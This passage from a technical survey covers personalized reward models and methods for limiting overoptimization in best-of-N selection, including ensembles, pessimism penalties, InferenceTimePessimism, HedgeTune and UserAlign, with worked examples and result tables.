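A softmax then turns the distances into weights that add up to one, with the largest weight on the nearest base function. VRF does no fitting for a new user, so this takes under a millisecond once the language model has read the user's comparisons. Uncertainty about the user affects the weights only through the second term, which shifts weight toward base functions with wide distributions when that uncertainty is high. If all the base functions had the same σ_k, this term would cancel in the softmax, and two users with the same μ_u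 would get the same weights even if one had made a single comparison and the other fifty.

The third component is a training loss that gives less influence to comparisons on which the base functions disagree. For a pair of answers, let Δ_k be the difference in the score from base function k. VRF computes the weighted mean m = Σ w_k Δ_k and the weighted variance v = Σ w_k(Δ_k − m)², and predicts the user's choice with probability

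σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where σ is the logistic function. If two base functions with equal weights give differences of 3 and −1, then m = 1 and v = 4. The predicted probability is 65%, where the ordinary Bradley-Terry model would give 73%. However, v measures disagreement among the base functions and not ignorance about the user. If a system knew for certain that she cared equally about both qualities, v would still be 4.

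On PRISM, replacing this loss with the ordinary one lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 58.2%. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the choices of new users, for PRISM participants and for simulated users whose rewards are weighted sums of ten existing reward models.

| Method | Simulated users | PRISM users |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everybody | 90.5% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 58.8% |
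| PAL | 89.3% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 61.6% |

On real users, VRF beats the shared reward by 1.4 points, and using a language model 13 times larger raised VRF's accuracy by less than one point. Simulated users are a more favorable test for VRF because their rewards have the form it assumes. Another method, PReF, did worse on simulated users when it had less data about them. It predicted 94.4% of choices for users it had trained on, with 45 comparisons each, but only 81.1% for new users with nine. For those new users, ignoring their choices and using the shared reward would have been better.

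Lee and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons per PRISM user between one and nine. VRF was the most accurate throughout, and its lead over PAL, the next best, was largest with a single comparison, at 1.9 points. One comparison reveals very little about a user, so this lead probably comes from a better model of users in general.

VRF's predicted probabilities were better calibrated than the shared reward's on PRISM, where the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. The gap grew slightly on one of two versions of a summarization dataset. VRF's calibration was compared only with the shared reward's, and rescaling the shared reward's predictions might have achieved much of the improvement.

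For the best-of-N test, GPT-5 mini wrote eight answers to each prompt, each in the style of one base function. GPT-5.1 read the user's profile and compared the answer each method picked with the one the shared reward picked. VRF had the highest win rate in every group, including users with only three to five comparisons. Lee and colleagues report win rates relative to the lowest one in the experiment, so their results rank the methods but don't show how often VRF's pick beat the shared reward's. Because N was fixed at eight, the results also can't show whether VRF delays or prevents overoptimization.

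VRF chooses among candidates by the weighted sum of their base scores, with no penalty for uncertainty. Its results are therefore evidence for using uncertainty in training and in estimating the weights, but they don't test whether penalizing uncertainty at selection helps.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes another way to limit confidence. Its reward model takes between 1 and 16 example comparisons in its prompt and returns a probability for a new pair, together with a measure of how much evidence supports that probability. In one setting of the training loss, the best prediction for an observed choice after n examples is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten. This ceiling is sensible, since the weakly penalized logistic fit reached 99% after ten consistent choices. But n counts every example, whether or not it concerns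 the quality on which the new pair differs. A ceiling that applies equally to all pairs also leaves the ranking of candidates unchanged, so it cannot by itself improve best-of-N.

### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

Pessimistic selection began with reward models trained on large pooled datasets. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons from 46,000 prompts, each with a different random seed. They took the labels from a larger gold model and, in some runs, flipped a quarter of them to imitate human disagreement. They scored each answer by the average of the five rewards, the lowest of the five, or the average minus a multiple of their variance.

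Neither of the two pessimistic scores showed any overoptimization in best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates (about 8.4 nats), but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones.

An ensemble removes errors that its members make independently. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* for exponential tilting with the average of n reward models. As n grows, the true reward approaches the value it would have with infinitely many such models, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If the models share a bias, the system converges on the biased reward. The guarantee is also weakest where overoptimization is most likely, because its worst-case constant grows exponentially with the steering strength.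 For rewards between −3 and 3, the constant is about 400 at a strength of 1 and over 300,000 at a strength of 2.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found such shared biases in practice. They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on human comparisons, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary pairs, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs did best. In the summarization task, the summaries they picked beat the unsteered model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single models.

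No ensemble caught the errors that all its members made. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble trained for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of those in the training comparisons. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, and omitted numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The models would then disagree little, so penalizing disagreement would have little effect.

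An ensemble of models trained on the same ten choices would show no uncertainty about a single user's weights, because the penalized logistic fit has only one maximum and every random seed would produce the same weights. To estimate the uncertainty, an operator would have to refit the weights on random resamples of the user's choices or draw weights from the posterior.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the Laplace approximation to a neural reward model. Their formula for the variance of an answer's reward is φᵀH⁻¹φ with φ replaced by the gradient of the reward with respect to the network's weights. For a weighted sum of base functions, that gradient is φ, so the two formulas agree. They sampled up to 12,500 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts. As the plain reward model chose from more candidates, the gold score of its choices eventually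 declined, and penalizing either the standard deviation or the variance considerably reduced this decline. Combining the penalty with an ensemble worked better than the ensemble alone. Again, the reward models were trained on large pooled datasets.

A cheaper method uses only the final layer of features of an existing reward model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, bound the error in an answer's reward by

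b√(eᵀM⁻¹e) + constant

where e is the answer's list of features, b sets the confidence level and M adds up eeᵀ over all the answers in the training comparisons. Unlike H, M counts the two answers of a pair separately. A pair of nearly identical answers adds as much to M as any other pair, although the choice between them reveals almost nothing. The formula therefore measures how familiar an answer is more than what the comparisons show about it.

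### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features for typical answers sampled from the language model. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those it was trained on. Their "caution" score is the reward minus a multiple of this error.

They tested it on questions with checkable answers, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a pooled reward model and up to 512 candidates. The small network's training prompts all came from GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

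| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Selecting answers by reward alone produces the familiar rise and fall in performance on all three datasets. On GSM8K, the caution penalty removed most of the fall and raised the peak. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty lowered it to 996th.

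The last row suggests why the method works. Using the penalty without the reward selects the most typical answer, yet this beat the reward model at its best N on every dataset. On two of the three, adding the reward to the penalty made the results worse. When a language model usually gets a question right, its typical answer is likely to be correct and to follow the requested format.

This reasoning doesn't carry over to personal taste. The typical answer is what the model would write for anyone, and a user asks for personalization because she wants something else. A penalty for unfamiliarity would lower the scores of garbled or bizarre candidates, but also of candidates in an unusual style that one user loves. A better measure would compare a candidate with the answers the user has judged, of which there are at most twenty after ten comparisons.

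### Whether the system should be pessimistic

If the prior and the choice model are correct, the posterior mean already accounts for the uncertainty, so any penalty that changes the selection lowers the average true reward. In the earlier example, picking the short answer instead of the very formal one lowers it by 0.14. The penalty can still be defended on the grounds that the operator may care about more than the average, or that the posterior may be wrong.

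If the posterior is right, the very formal answer is worse than an average, unsteered answer for 12% of the users who would make the same ten choices as the user in the example, while the short answer is worse for only 3%. An operator may think this reduction is worth a loss of 0.14. The argument is stronger for personalization than for a single decision, because an error in a user's weights recurs on every prompt, so her losses don't average out.

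How much protection a user needs depends on how much a bad answer would harm her. Someone who can ask for another draft with one click loses little. A pessimistic system also learns more slowly from ordinary use, because it avoids the qualities for which it has the least evidence of the user's preferences.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues argue that penalizing each answer separately is too pessimistic. The penalty assumes the worst possible weights for each answer, but no single set of weights is the worst for all of them. If a user gets one answer that is a unit more formal than average and another that is a unit less formal, an error in her formality weight makes one answer worse than estimated and the other better by the same amount. Their method, designed for reinforcement learning with pooled rewards, finds the single set of weights that is worst for the model's average behavior, measured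 against a set of acceptable reference answers. This is closer to the actual risk for a user who sees many answers.

The second defense is to correct the posterior, which may be wrong. This is often better than adding a penalty. Suppose that among earlier users, the weight on formality had a standard deviation of only 0.5, while the system assumed 1. With the correct prior, her two choices of the more formal answer raise the estimated weight to 0.22 instead of 0.67. The very formal candidate's mean falls to 0.86 and the short one's to 1.32, so the short answer wins without any penalty. A system with data on earlier users can make this correction and should do so before anyone tunes κ.

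The remaining errors are ones that the operator suspects but can't model. Pessimism helps with them if the answers that the proxy overrates also have large standard deviations, which is plausible for odd combinations of qualities. But it can fail because the penalty steers selection toward the qualities that the comparisons covered most. If each of the ten pairs contained a long answer and a moderately short one, the standard deviation for brevity is small, and the penalty makes the shortest of 64 candidates relatively more attractive. That candidate may lack sources that the user wants.

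### Why uncertain weights cannot reveal a missing base function

The posterior describes uncertainty about the weights on the listed base functions and is computed as if that list were complete. Suppose two candidates have identical base scores, but only one names its sources. Both have the same φ, so they have the same mean and standard deviation, and no value of κ can separate them, however much the user cares about sources.

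A missing quality can make the system more certain, even though the user's choices look erratic. For example, with β = 1 and ten pairs that differ by one unit of brevity, a user who chooses by sources might pick the shorter answer five times. The fitted weight is then zero and every fitted probability is 50%, the value at which a comparison adds the most to H. The standard deviation of the weight is therefore 0.53, lower than the 0.65 for the user who picked the shorter answer every time. After a thousand such choices it would be 0.06. The system would then be correct in its near certainty that she doesn't care about brevity, but it would also report almost no uncertainty about which answers she likes, which is badly wrong.

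A poor fit could reveal the problem if she had made more choices. Eight weights can nearly always fit ten choices perfectly, so choices that depend on sources will usually look like consistent choices about something else.

Adding a fixed amount of uncertainty for whatever the base functions miss doesn't help either, because it is the same for every answer. Zhang, Ton and colleagues drop the constant in their bound when comparing answers for this reason. To change the selection usefully, the extra uncertainty would have to be larger for the answers in which the missing quality matters. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly criticize uncertainty estimates computed by formula, which account for the limited number of comparisons but not for the model's pretrained features.

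Training several sets of base functions separately would capture some of this uncertainty. If one set responds to sources and another doesn't, their scores will differ. But if no user in the training data cared about sources, every set will probably miss them. Evidence of the missing quality then has to come from outside the fitted reward, for example from a user who rejects an answer the system was confident she would like and explains why.

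## Limiting how hard the system searches

An operator who can't tell which answers a proxy overrates can still search less hard. The pessimistic score changes how the candidates rank, but other methods keep the fitted reward and limit how strongly it influences the answer the user sees. Each of these methods has a setting for search strength, and the main difficulty is finding the right value when a user has made only ten choices.

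### How the proxy's error limits the search

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much harm a proxy of a given accuracy can do. For one prompt, let r* be the true reward and r̂ the proxy reward, both between 0 and a maximum R. The error ε is the root-mean-square difference between them over the original model's answers:

ε² = E[(r̂ − r*)²]

The result also depends on coverage, which describes how often the original model π₀ already writes the answers that a better policy π* would give. Huang and colleagues measure it by

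C = E[π*(y)/π₀(y)]

where the average runs over answers y from π*. If π* picks at random among the best 5% of the original model's answers, each of these answers becomes 20 times as likely, so C = 20.

Regret here is the average true reward of π* minus that of the steered system. For large enough N, and leaving out constants, the regret of best-of-N is at most

R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √N·ε

The first term shrinks with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as those of π*. The second term grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as before. If the proxy's errors occur only in the answers that become N times as likely, the mean squared error among the returned answers is N times ε², so the root mean squared error is √N times ε.

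Suppose a proxy scores every answer correctly except one in a thousand, which is worthless but gets the top score. Best-of-4 returns a worthless answer 0.4% of the time, best-of-64 6%, and best-of-1,000 63%. On answers sampled without selection, the proxy is almost perfect, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the N that minimizes the bound is proportional to ε^(−2/3), and the regret at that N is proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-N can do no better than this, whatever N is. They also prove that no method can guarantee a regret below √C·ε/4. This limit is proportional to ε, so for accurate proxies it is much lower than what best-of-N can guarantee. Best-of-N falls short because N has to be large to find good answers but small to avoid overrated ones.

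### InferenceTimePessimism

The algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate number β to control how strongly the system selects. It works as follows:

1. Sample N candidates and score them with the proxy.
2. Find the threshold t at which max(0, r̂ − t)/β averages 1 over the candidates.
3. Go through a batch of candidates in order, accepting each with probability max(0, r̂ − t)/(R − t).
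4. Return the first accepted candidate, or one more random sample if the system accepts none.

Suppose five candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, with R = 1 and β = 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.47. The system rejects the two lowest candidates and accepts the others with probabilities of 25%, 62.5% and 100%. If it draws from these five at random until it accepts one, it returns the candidates scoring 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 13%, 33% and 53% of the time, respectively. With β = 0.02, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the system always returns the top candidate, as best-of-5 would.

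As N grows, the threshold approaches a fixed value, and no answer becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely as before. For β = 0.2 the limit is six times, so the worthless answer in the earlier example appears at most 0.6% of the time, even with a million candidates. The rule comes from maximizing the proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of each probability ratio and so penalizes large increases in an answer's probability much more than KL divergence does. With KL divergence and the same β, exponential tilting can make an answer up to 148 times as likely.

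With β = ε/√C and enough candidates, the regret is at most a constant times √C·ε, which matches the limit for any method. For any other β, the bound is higher, but adding candidates still cannot push the regret above it. The operator must know both ε and C to choose the best β.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on questions with checkable answers, using four reward models trained on large pooled datasets. They compared best-of-8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism, which was also limited to 8,192 candidates. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy for the language model Mistral-7B, relative to a single unselected answer. MATH problems come from competitions and are harder than those in GSM8K.

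| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4% | −12% | +10% | −20% |
| GEMMA-RM | +25% | +22% | +46% | +47% |
| LLAMA-RM | +57% | +58% | +130% | +133% |
| ARMO-RM | +53% | +64% | +91% | +102% |

InferenceTimePessimism helped most with the weakest reward model, OASST. It did at least as well as best-of-N in all 11 reported tests with OASST, across language models and tasks. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N did better in 14 of 22 tests, though many of these differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also gives InferenceTimePessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each test but kept N at 8,192. They found that best-of-N performed about as well when N was well chosen.

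### Whether a well-chosen N is good enough

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that best-of-N looks suboptimal because of how Huang and colleagues measured success and error. They replace average true reward with the win rate, which is the chance that the user prefers the steered answer to one from the original model. They also replace the squared error with the pairwise error, the share of random pairs of ordinary answers that the proxy puts in the wrong order. (Block is an author of both papers.)

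With these measures, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most N times the pairwise error, plus a term for good answers that the original model rarely writes. Sriraman and Block prove that no method can guarantee much less regret than best-of-N with the best N. The earlier result depended on rare answers with very high rewards. Such answers can raise the average reward considerably but hardly affect the win rate, because a huge improvement and a slight one both count as one win.

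The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. They also agree that too large an N does harm, and that a well-chosen N is nearly optimal when every answer is either right or wrong. Win rate is the more natural measure when the only feedback is a set of choices. However, a user who gets a slightly better answer on nine prompts and a useless one on the tenth has a win rate of 90% and may still be worse off.

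Sriraman and Block also propose a simpler way to limit the search's strength to a chosen value, B. The system samples N candidates and picks at random among the top N/B. With N = 1,024 and B = 16, it picks one of the top 64. No answer then becomes more than about 16 times as likely, however many candidates it samples. They prove that when the goal is win rate, the chi-squared method's regret can be many times higher than this rule's. But an operator still has to choose B, which is about as hard as choosing N.

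These bounds are not useful for a user who has made ten choices. In the earlier linear example with eight base functions, the proxy puts 26% of ordinary pairs in the wrong order after ten choices. The bound of N times the pairwise error therefore exceeds 1 once N reaches 4, but a win rate can never exceed 1 anyway.

### Finding the peak with true-reward scores

HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best N from data instead of a bound. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards, and replaces each proxy reward by its rank u. If Q(u) is again the average true reward at rank u, the best N satisfies

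∫ Q(u)·(1 + N log u)·u^(N−1) du = 0

The left side is the rate at which the average true reward of best-of-N changes with N. At N = 64, the factor 1 + N log u is positive for roughly the top 1.6% of answers and negative for the rest, so the equation compares the true reward of the best-ranked answers with that of the answers just below them. The equation also holds where the average true reward is lowest, so an operator should compare the average true reward at the solution with its values at N = 1 and at the largest N the compute budget allows.

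The same method can tune soft best-of-N, where the best steering strength is the one at which true reward and proxy rank are uncorrelated among the returned answers. It can also tune Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced and which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with the result as N. The returned answer's rank u then has density (μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)), which is close to the density from exponential tilting by rank. When Best-of-Poisson and tilting reach the same average rank, their KL divergences from the original model differ by at most 0.007 nats. Best-of-Poisson therefore approximates tilting with little compute, and an operator can adjust μ continuously, while N has to be a whole number.

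Khalaf and colleagues tested hedging on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, using a proxy that ranked the responses correctly except at the top, where they reversed the order. When they reversed the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best steering strength gained about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold reward model. Where the true reward rose and then fell, a well-chosen setting reached the peak. Where the proxy ranked answers the wrong way at every N, the best setting was no steering. Finding the best setting requires true-reward scores for a sample of answers, at least once.

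### Warning signs at the top of the ranking

Best-of-Tails, by Hsu and colleagues, adjusts the selection rule for each prompt without true-reward labels. It looks at the highest proxy rewards, about √N of them, and measures how tightly they cluster near the maximum possible score. From this it calculates a number α between 1 and 2, and gives a candidate with reward r the weight

(1 + (α − 1)·r/λ)^(1/(α − 1))

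where λ is small for strong selection. Near α = 1, the weights are those of soft best-of-N, and at α = 2 they are linear in the reward. For example, with λ = 0.1, a candidate that scores 1.0 is 148 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5 when α is close to 1. It is 2.9 times as likely at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times as likely at α = 2.

The rule favors high-scoring candidates less strongly when many candidates score near the maximum than when few do. Hsu and colleagues call the first case heavy-tailed, but they use the term differently from the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier. In their tests with pooled reward models and up to 1,024 candidates, Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than the chi-squared rule and avoided the decline that best-of-N showed at larger numbers of candidates.

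The tail estimate needs no labels, but an operator still has to choose the number of top scores to use, the point at which the rule becomes cautious, and λ. The estimate is noisy below about 50 candidates, and at N = 64 it uses only eight scores. It also requires a maximum possible score, which a user's weighted sum of base functions may not have. Like any rule based on scores alone, it can't distinguish excellent answers from overrated ones.

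Gui and colleagues instead check the reward model's top-ranked answers against true outcomes. For each task and reward model, they split the prompts into two halves. On one half, they compare the answers the reward model ranks in the top eighth with the average answer. If the top answers are worse, they limit N to the value that worked best on that half and test this limit on the other half.

In the six combinations of task and pooled reward model where the top answers were worse than average, limiting N and using a version of soft best-of-N each raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. The check is therefore mainly useful for identifying where a limit is needed. One reward model did best at N = 2, and with three others, any selection made results worse.

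Their method gives no assurance about using more candidates than were tested. If a proxy fails only in the top 0.1% of its ranking, the failure will barely affect best-of-32 but could greatly affect best-of-1,000. The best N can also change even when the proxy stays the same. Gui and colleagues used a reward model called Tulu to score the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, once with the question and once without it. Leaving out the question, which also changed the format of the input, moved the best N from 64 to 4. Without the question, accuracy fell by 6 points between N = 4 and N = 256.

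### Stopping at an acceptable answer

The strength of a search matters less if the system stops as soon as it has a good enough answer. A reward fitted to ordinary comparisons can't show when that is, because it has no absolute level. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve this by letting the person reject every answer shown. They set the reward of this outside option to zero, so the probability of choosing answer i is

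exp(r_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(r_j))

where the sum runs over the answers shown. An answer with a positive reward is then acceptable, meaning that the person would choose it over nothing more often than not.

The system generates candidates in batches and stops when the highest reward so far exceeds a threshold. A fixed threshold of zero makes the search faster, while a threshold that rises with the number of candidates makes it safer. Rho and Lee set the rising threshold using rewards from hard prompts, where the model rarely writes an acceptable answer. If 97% of these rewards are below zero, the threshold after 16 candidates is the 99.8th percentile of them, because the best of 16 such candidates stays below it 97% of the time.

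They tested this on movie reviews, using a sentiment model as the true reward and 10,000 simulated choices to train the proxy. The table compares best-of-32 with two batches of 16.

| Method | Unacceptable answers approved | Acceptable answers approved | Acceptable answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 210 | 1,539 | 74 |
| Two batches, threshold of zero | 225 | 1,510 | 73 |
| Two batches, rising threshold | 63 | 1,053 | 548 |

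The rising threshold reduced the number of approved unacceptable answers by 70%, from 210 to 63, but it also lowered the share of acceptable answers approved from 95% to 66%. With a threshold of zero, the system approved slightly more unacceptable answers than best-of-32 did, so splitting the search into batches did not itself prevent failures, though it reduced running time by 22%. Applying a higher threshold to ordinary best-of-32 might have prevented about as many failures.

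A "neither" button would be easy to add to a user's ten questions, and each rejection would help show how good an answer must be for her to accept it. With shared base functions, the system would have to estimate only this one number in addition to her weights, provided that her standards don't vary too much between prompts. The thresholds could come from other users. But Rho and Lee identify hard prompts by the proxy's scores, so if the proxy overrates answers, their method will miss some of the prompts where a strict threshold matters most.

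### Setting the search for one user

The table compares what each method needs with what a new user's ten choices can provide.

| Method | Needed to set the strength of search | What ten choices provide |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, or random choice from the top | The proxy's error and coverage, or labeled answers | At most a rough estimate of the error |
| InferenceTimePessimism | The same | The same |
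| HedgeTune | Proxy and true rewards for many answers | No true rewards |
| Best-of-Tails | A maximum score and three settings | None of these |
| Tail calibration | True outcomes for top-ranked answers | Usually none |
| Outside option | Rejections and a stopping threshold | A rough level, if she can reject both answers |

A user can run any of these methods after ten choices, but she can't tune them, because the best N depends on how much she would like the top-ranked answers in a large pool and her choices are between ordinary answers. The setting therefore has to come from other users. An operator could run the experiment proposed earlier, in which people judge answers selected at several values of N, and give new users the N that worked best on average for people who had made ten choices.

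Replacing a person's judgments with a second reward fitted to all of her choices would give misleading results, though it would take less work. If both rewards use the same base functions, neither measures qualities that those functions miss, so the test would give too large an N. The operator should also repeat the test after changing the language model, the base functions or the way the proxy processes an answer, because such changes can affect the results, as Tulu's sensitivity to input format shows.

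Users who have made more choices have better proxies, so it makes sense for the system to search harder on their behalf, but theory gives only a rough idea of how much harder. The √log M law describes how high true reward peaks, not the N at which it peaks. Huang and colleagues' bound gives a best N proportional to ε^(−2/3), where ε is the proxy's error. If the error falls with the square root of the number of choices, as it does for a weighted sum of known base functions, the best N grows with the cube root of that number. A user would then have to make eight times as many choices before the system should double N.

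The linear example suggests a much faster increase. The table applies this example to a user who dislikes extremes, with eight base functions and noise-free choices. The true reward is in standard deviations, without the penalty for extremes, and zero is the average reward of the original model's answers.

| Choices | Best N | True reward at best N | True reward at N = 64 | True reward at N = 1,000 |
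|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 67 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 190 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 40 | 430 | 1.44 | 1.37 | 1.43 |

In this example, collecting eight times as many choices makes the best N about 17 times larger. The bound is more conservative because it allows for errors concentrated in the few answers that a long search would find, while the errors in this example are spread evenly over all directions. Real proxies probably fall between these two cases.

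In the example, using N = 64 for everyone loses at most 0.07, because the true reward changes slowly near its peak. With N = 1,000 for everyone, the user with five choices loses over 40% of her gain. A moderate fixed N is therefore a reasonable default, and the main reason to consider the number of choices is to avoid searching very hard for new users. If she disliked extremes more strongly, every value in the second column would be lower.

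### Falling back on a population reward

When a user has made very few choices, a reward based on what most people like may serve her better than her own estimated reward. A system doesn't have to switch abruptly from one to the other. If λ̄ stands for the average weights of earlier users, it can replace the penalty (β/2)‖λ‖² in the logistic fit with

(β/2)‖λ − λ̄‖²

Before the user makes any choices, the fitted weights equal the population's. Each choice then moves them toward the user's own. The penalty strength β can be set from how much earlier users' weights vary, as with any prior.

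The linear example shows how much this can help. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the population's weights and the user's true weights. With eight base functions, and if the errors of the population and personal estimates are unrelated, the population reward is worth about

11·ρ²/(1 − ρ²)

noise-free choices. This comes to 4 choices for ρ = 0.5, 11 for ρ = 0.7 and 47 for ρ = 0.9. For a user with ρ = 0.7, a purely personal reward therefore needs 11 choices to overtake the population reward. The best combination of the two after ten choices has a cosine of 0.81, about the same as a personal reward after twenty.

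Existing results suggest that ρ is often high. On the PRISM conversations, Rezk and colleagues found no personalized reward that predicted new users' choices better than a single shared one. But the combination can work poorly for a user with unusual tastes. If her tastes are unrelated to the population's, the combination that is best for ρ = 0.7 lowers the cosine from 0.69 to 0.48.

A user's choices can give some warning that the reward estimated from them is unreliable. If she has made ten choices, the system can fit her reward to nine, predict the one left out, and repeat this for each choice. If the ten predictions were independent, a reward that is right 75% of the time would get at least six right 92% of the time, while one that is right half the time would do so 38% of the time. If her reward gets fewer than six right, the system can use the population reward instead. If the population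 reward also gets fewer than six of her choices right, the system has little reason to steer her answers.

The population reward also needs its own limit on N, because some of the general reward models that Ma and colleagues tested did worse with larger pools. More comparisons from other people make the population reward more accurate about the average user, but not about how this user differs from the average.

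## Asking the user more questions during the search

A user's choices between ordinary answers reveal little about how she would judge the highest-scoring answers in a large pool. A system can ask her directly during the search. After scoring 64 candidates, for example, it can show her two of the top ones and return the one she picks.

In the opening example, the reward fitted to the writing assistant's user favored answers simply for being short. If the system shows her the winner among the first four candidates next to the winner among all 64, she can turn down the one that is too short. As long as she picks the answer she values more, she gets the better of the two whatever is wrong with the fitted reward, even if the base reward functions miss the quality that makes her reject an answer.

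### What a question is worth

A question has value only if the reply can change which answer the system returns. Its value is the expected rise in true reward, given what the system already believes about the user. The earlier user has an estimated weight of 1.06 on brevity and 0.67 on formality, and the system has three candidates for her next prompt. Without another question, it returns the very formal answer, with an expected reward of 1.54. If she first compares that answer with the short one and always picks the one she values more, the expected reward is 1.94, so the question is worth 0.40.

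| Question | Value for this prompt |
|---|---|
| Very formal answer or short answer | 0.40 |
| Two answers that differ only by one unit of formality | 0.28 |
| Very formal answer or average answer | 0.17 |
| Short answer or average answer | 0 |

The last question doesn't help because the very formal answer still has the highest expected reward whichever answer she picks. Many questions about two random answers don't help for the same reason.

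When users make no errors, the most valuable question is which of two answers they prefer, with the pair chosen from those the system might return to maximize the expected reward of the better one. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) showed this for choices from a set in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, and *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) gives a version for pairs. Whatever question the system asks, it would return some answer A after one reply and some answer B after the other. If it had asked the user to choose between A and B instead, she would always have picked the better one, so she would have done at least as well.

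A question is worth less when the user sometimes answers it wrongly. If the user's clicks follow the Bradley-Terry model, asking them to choose between the very formal and the short answer is worth 0.20 instead of 0.40. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proves that picking the pair in the same way still gives a question whose value is within a constant of the best question's. But *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) notes that people answer unreliably when two items are nearly identical or have almost nothing in common. High-scoring candidates for the same prompt are often near-copies, so a system should look for two finalists that differ visibly.

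### How UserAlign finds an answer

UserAlign, which Pădurean and colleagues introduced in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, builds a whole search out of such questions. It uses no data from other users. A pretrained network describes each text answer with 64 numbers, and the user's reward is a weighted sum of them. For one prompt, the method works as follows:

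1. Generate a fixed pool of 20 answers, or 40 for images. Half are ordinary samples. For the other half, the model first lists different interests a user might have and then writes one answer for each.
2. Fit the weights to the choices so far. The answer with the highest score is the current best.
3. Consider every set of weights that the choices leave plausible, called the confidence set. Find the candidate that could lead the current best by the most under any of these weights. This is the challenger.
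4. If the challenger's largest possible lead is no more than a threshold ε, return the current best. Otherwise, ask the user to choose between the two and go back to step 2.

UserAlign asks the user another question when it is uncertain about a candidate, whereas a pessimistic score would lower that candidate's rating. With ε = 0.5, it stops asking when the challenger has at most a 62% chance of being chosen, even under the plausible weights that favor it most.

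The original version of the confidence set contains all weights whose log loss is within a certain allowance of the best fit's. Pădurean and colleagues prove that with this set, the returned answer is within ε of the best in the pool with high probability. But with 64 features, the allowance after ten choices is about 690, while no weights of the permitted length can have a loss above about 30. The set therefore excludes none of them, even after 199 choices. The challenger is then always the candidate least like the current best, so the system can keep asking the same question.

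The practical version assumes that every choice is free of error, so it keeps only weights that score each chosen answer at least as high as the rejected one. The table shows how often simulated users preferred the final answer to the model's default answer when UserAlign continued until no challenger could take the lead (ε = 0).

| Task | With the shortcut | Without the shortcut | Random questions |
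|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner ideas | 98.7% after 19 questions | 84.7% after 199 | 90.0% after 20 |
| Travel ideas | 100% after 21 | 76.7% after 199 | 85.3% after 20 |
| Images | 94.7% after 49 | 59.3% after 199 | 84.0% after 50 |
| Questions from various fields | 96.3% after 21 | 72.5% after 199 | 81.6% after 20 |

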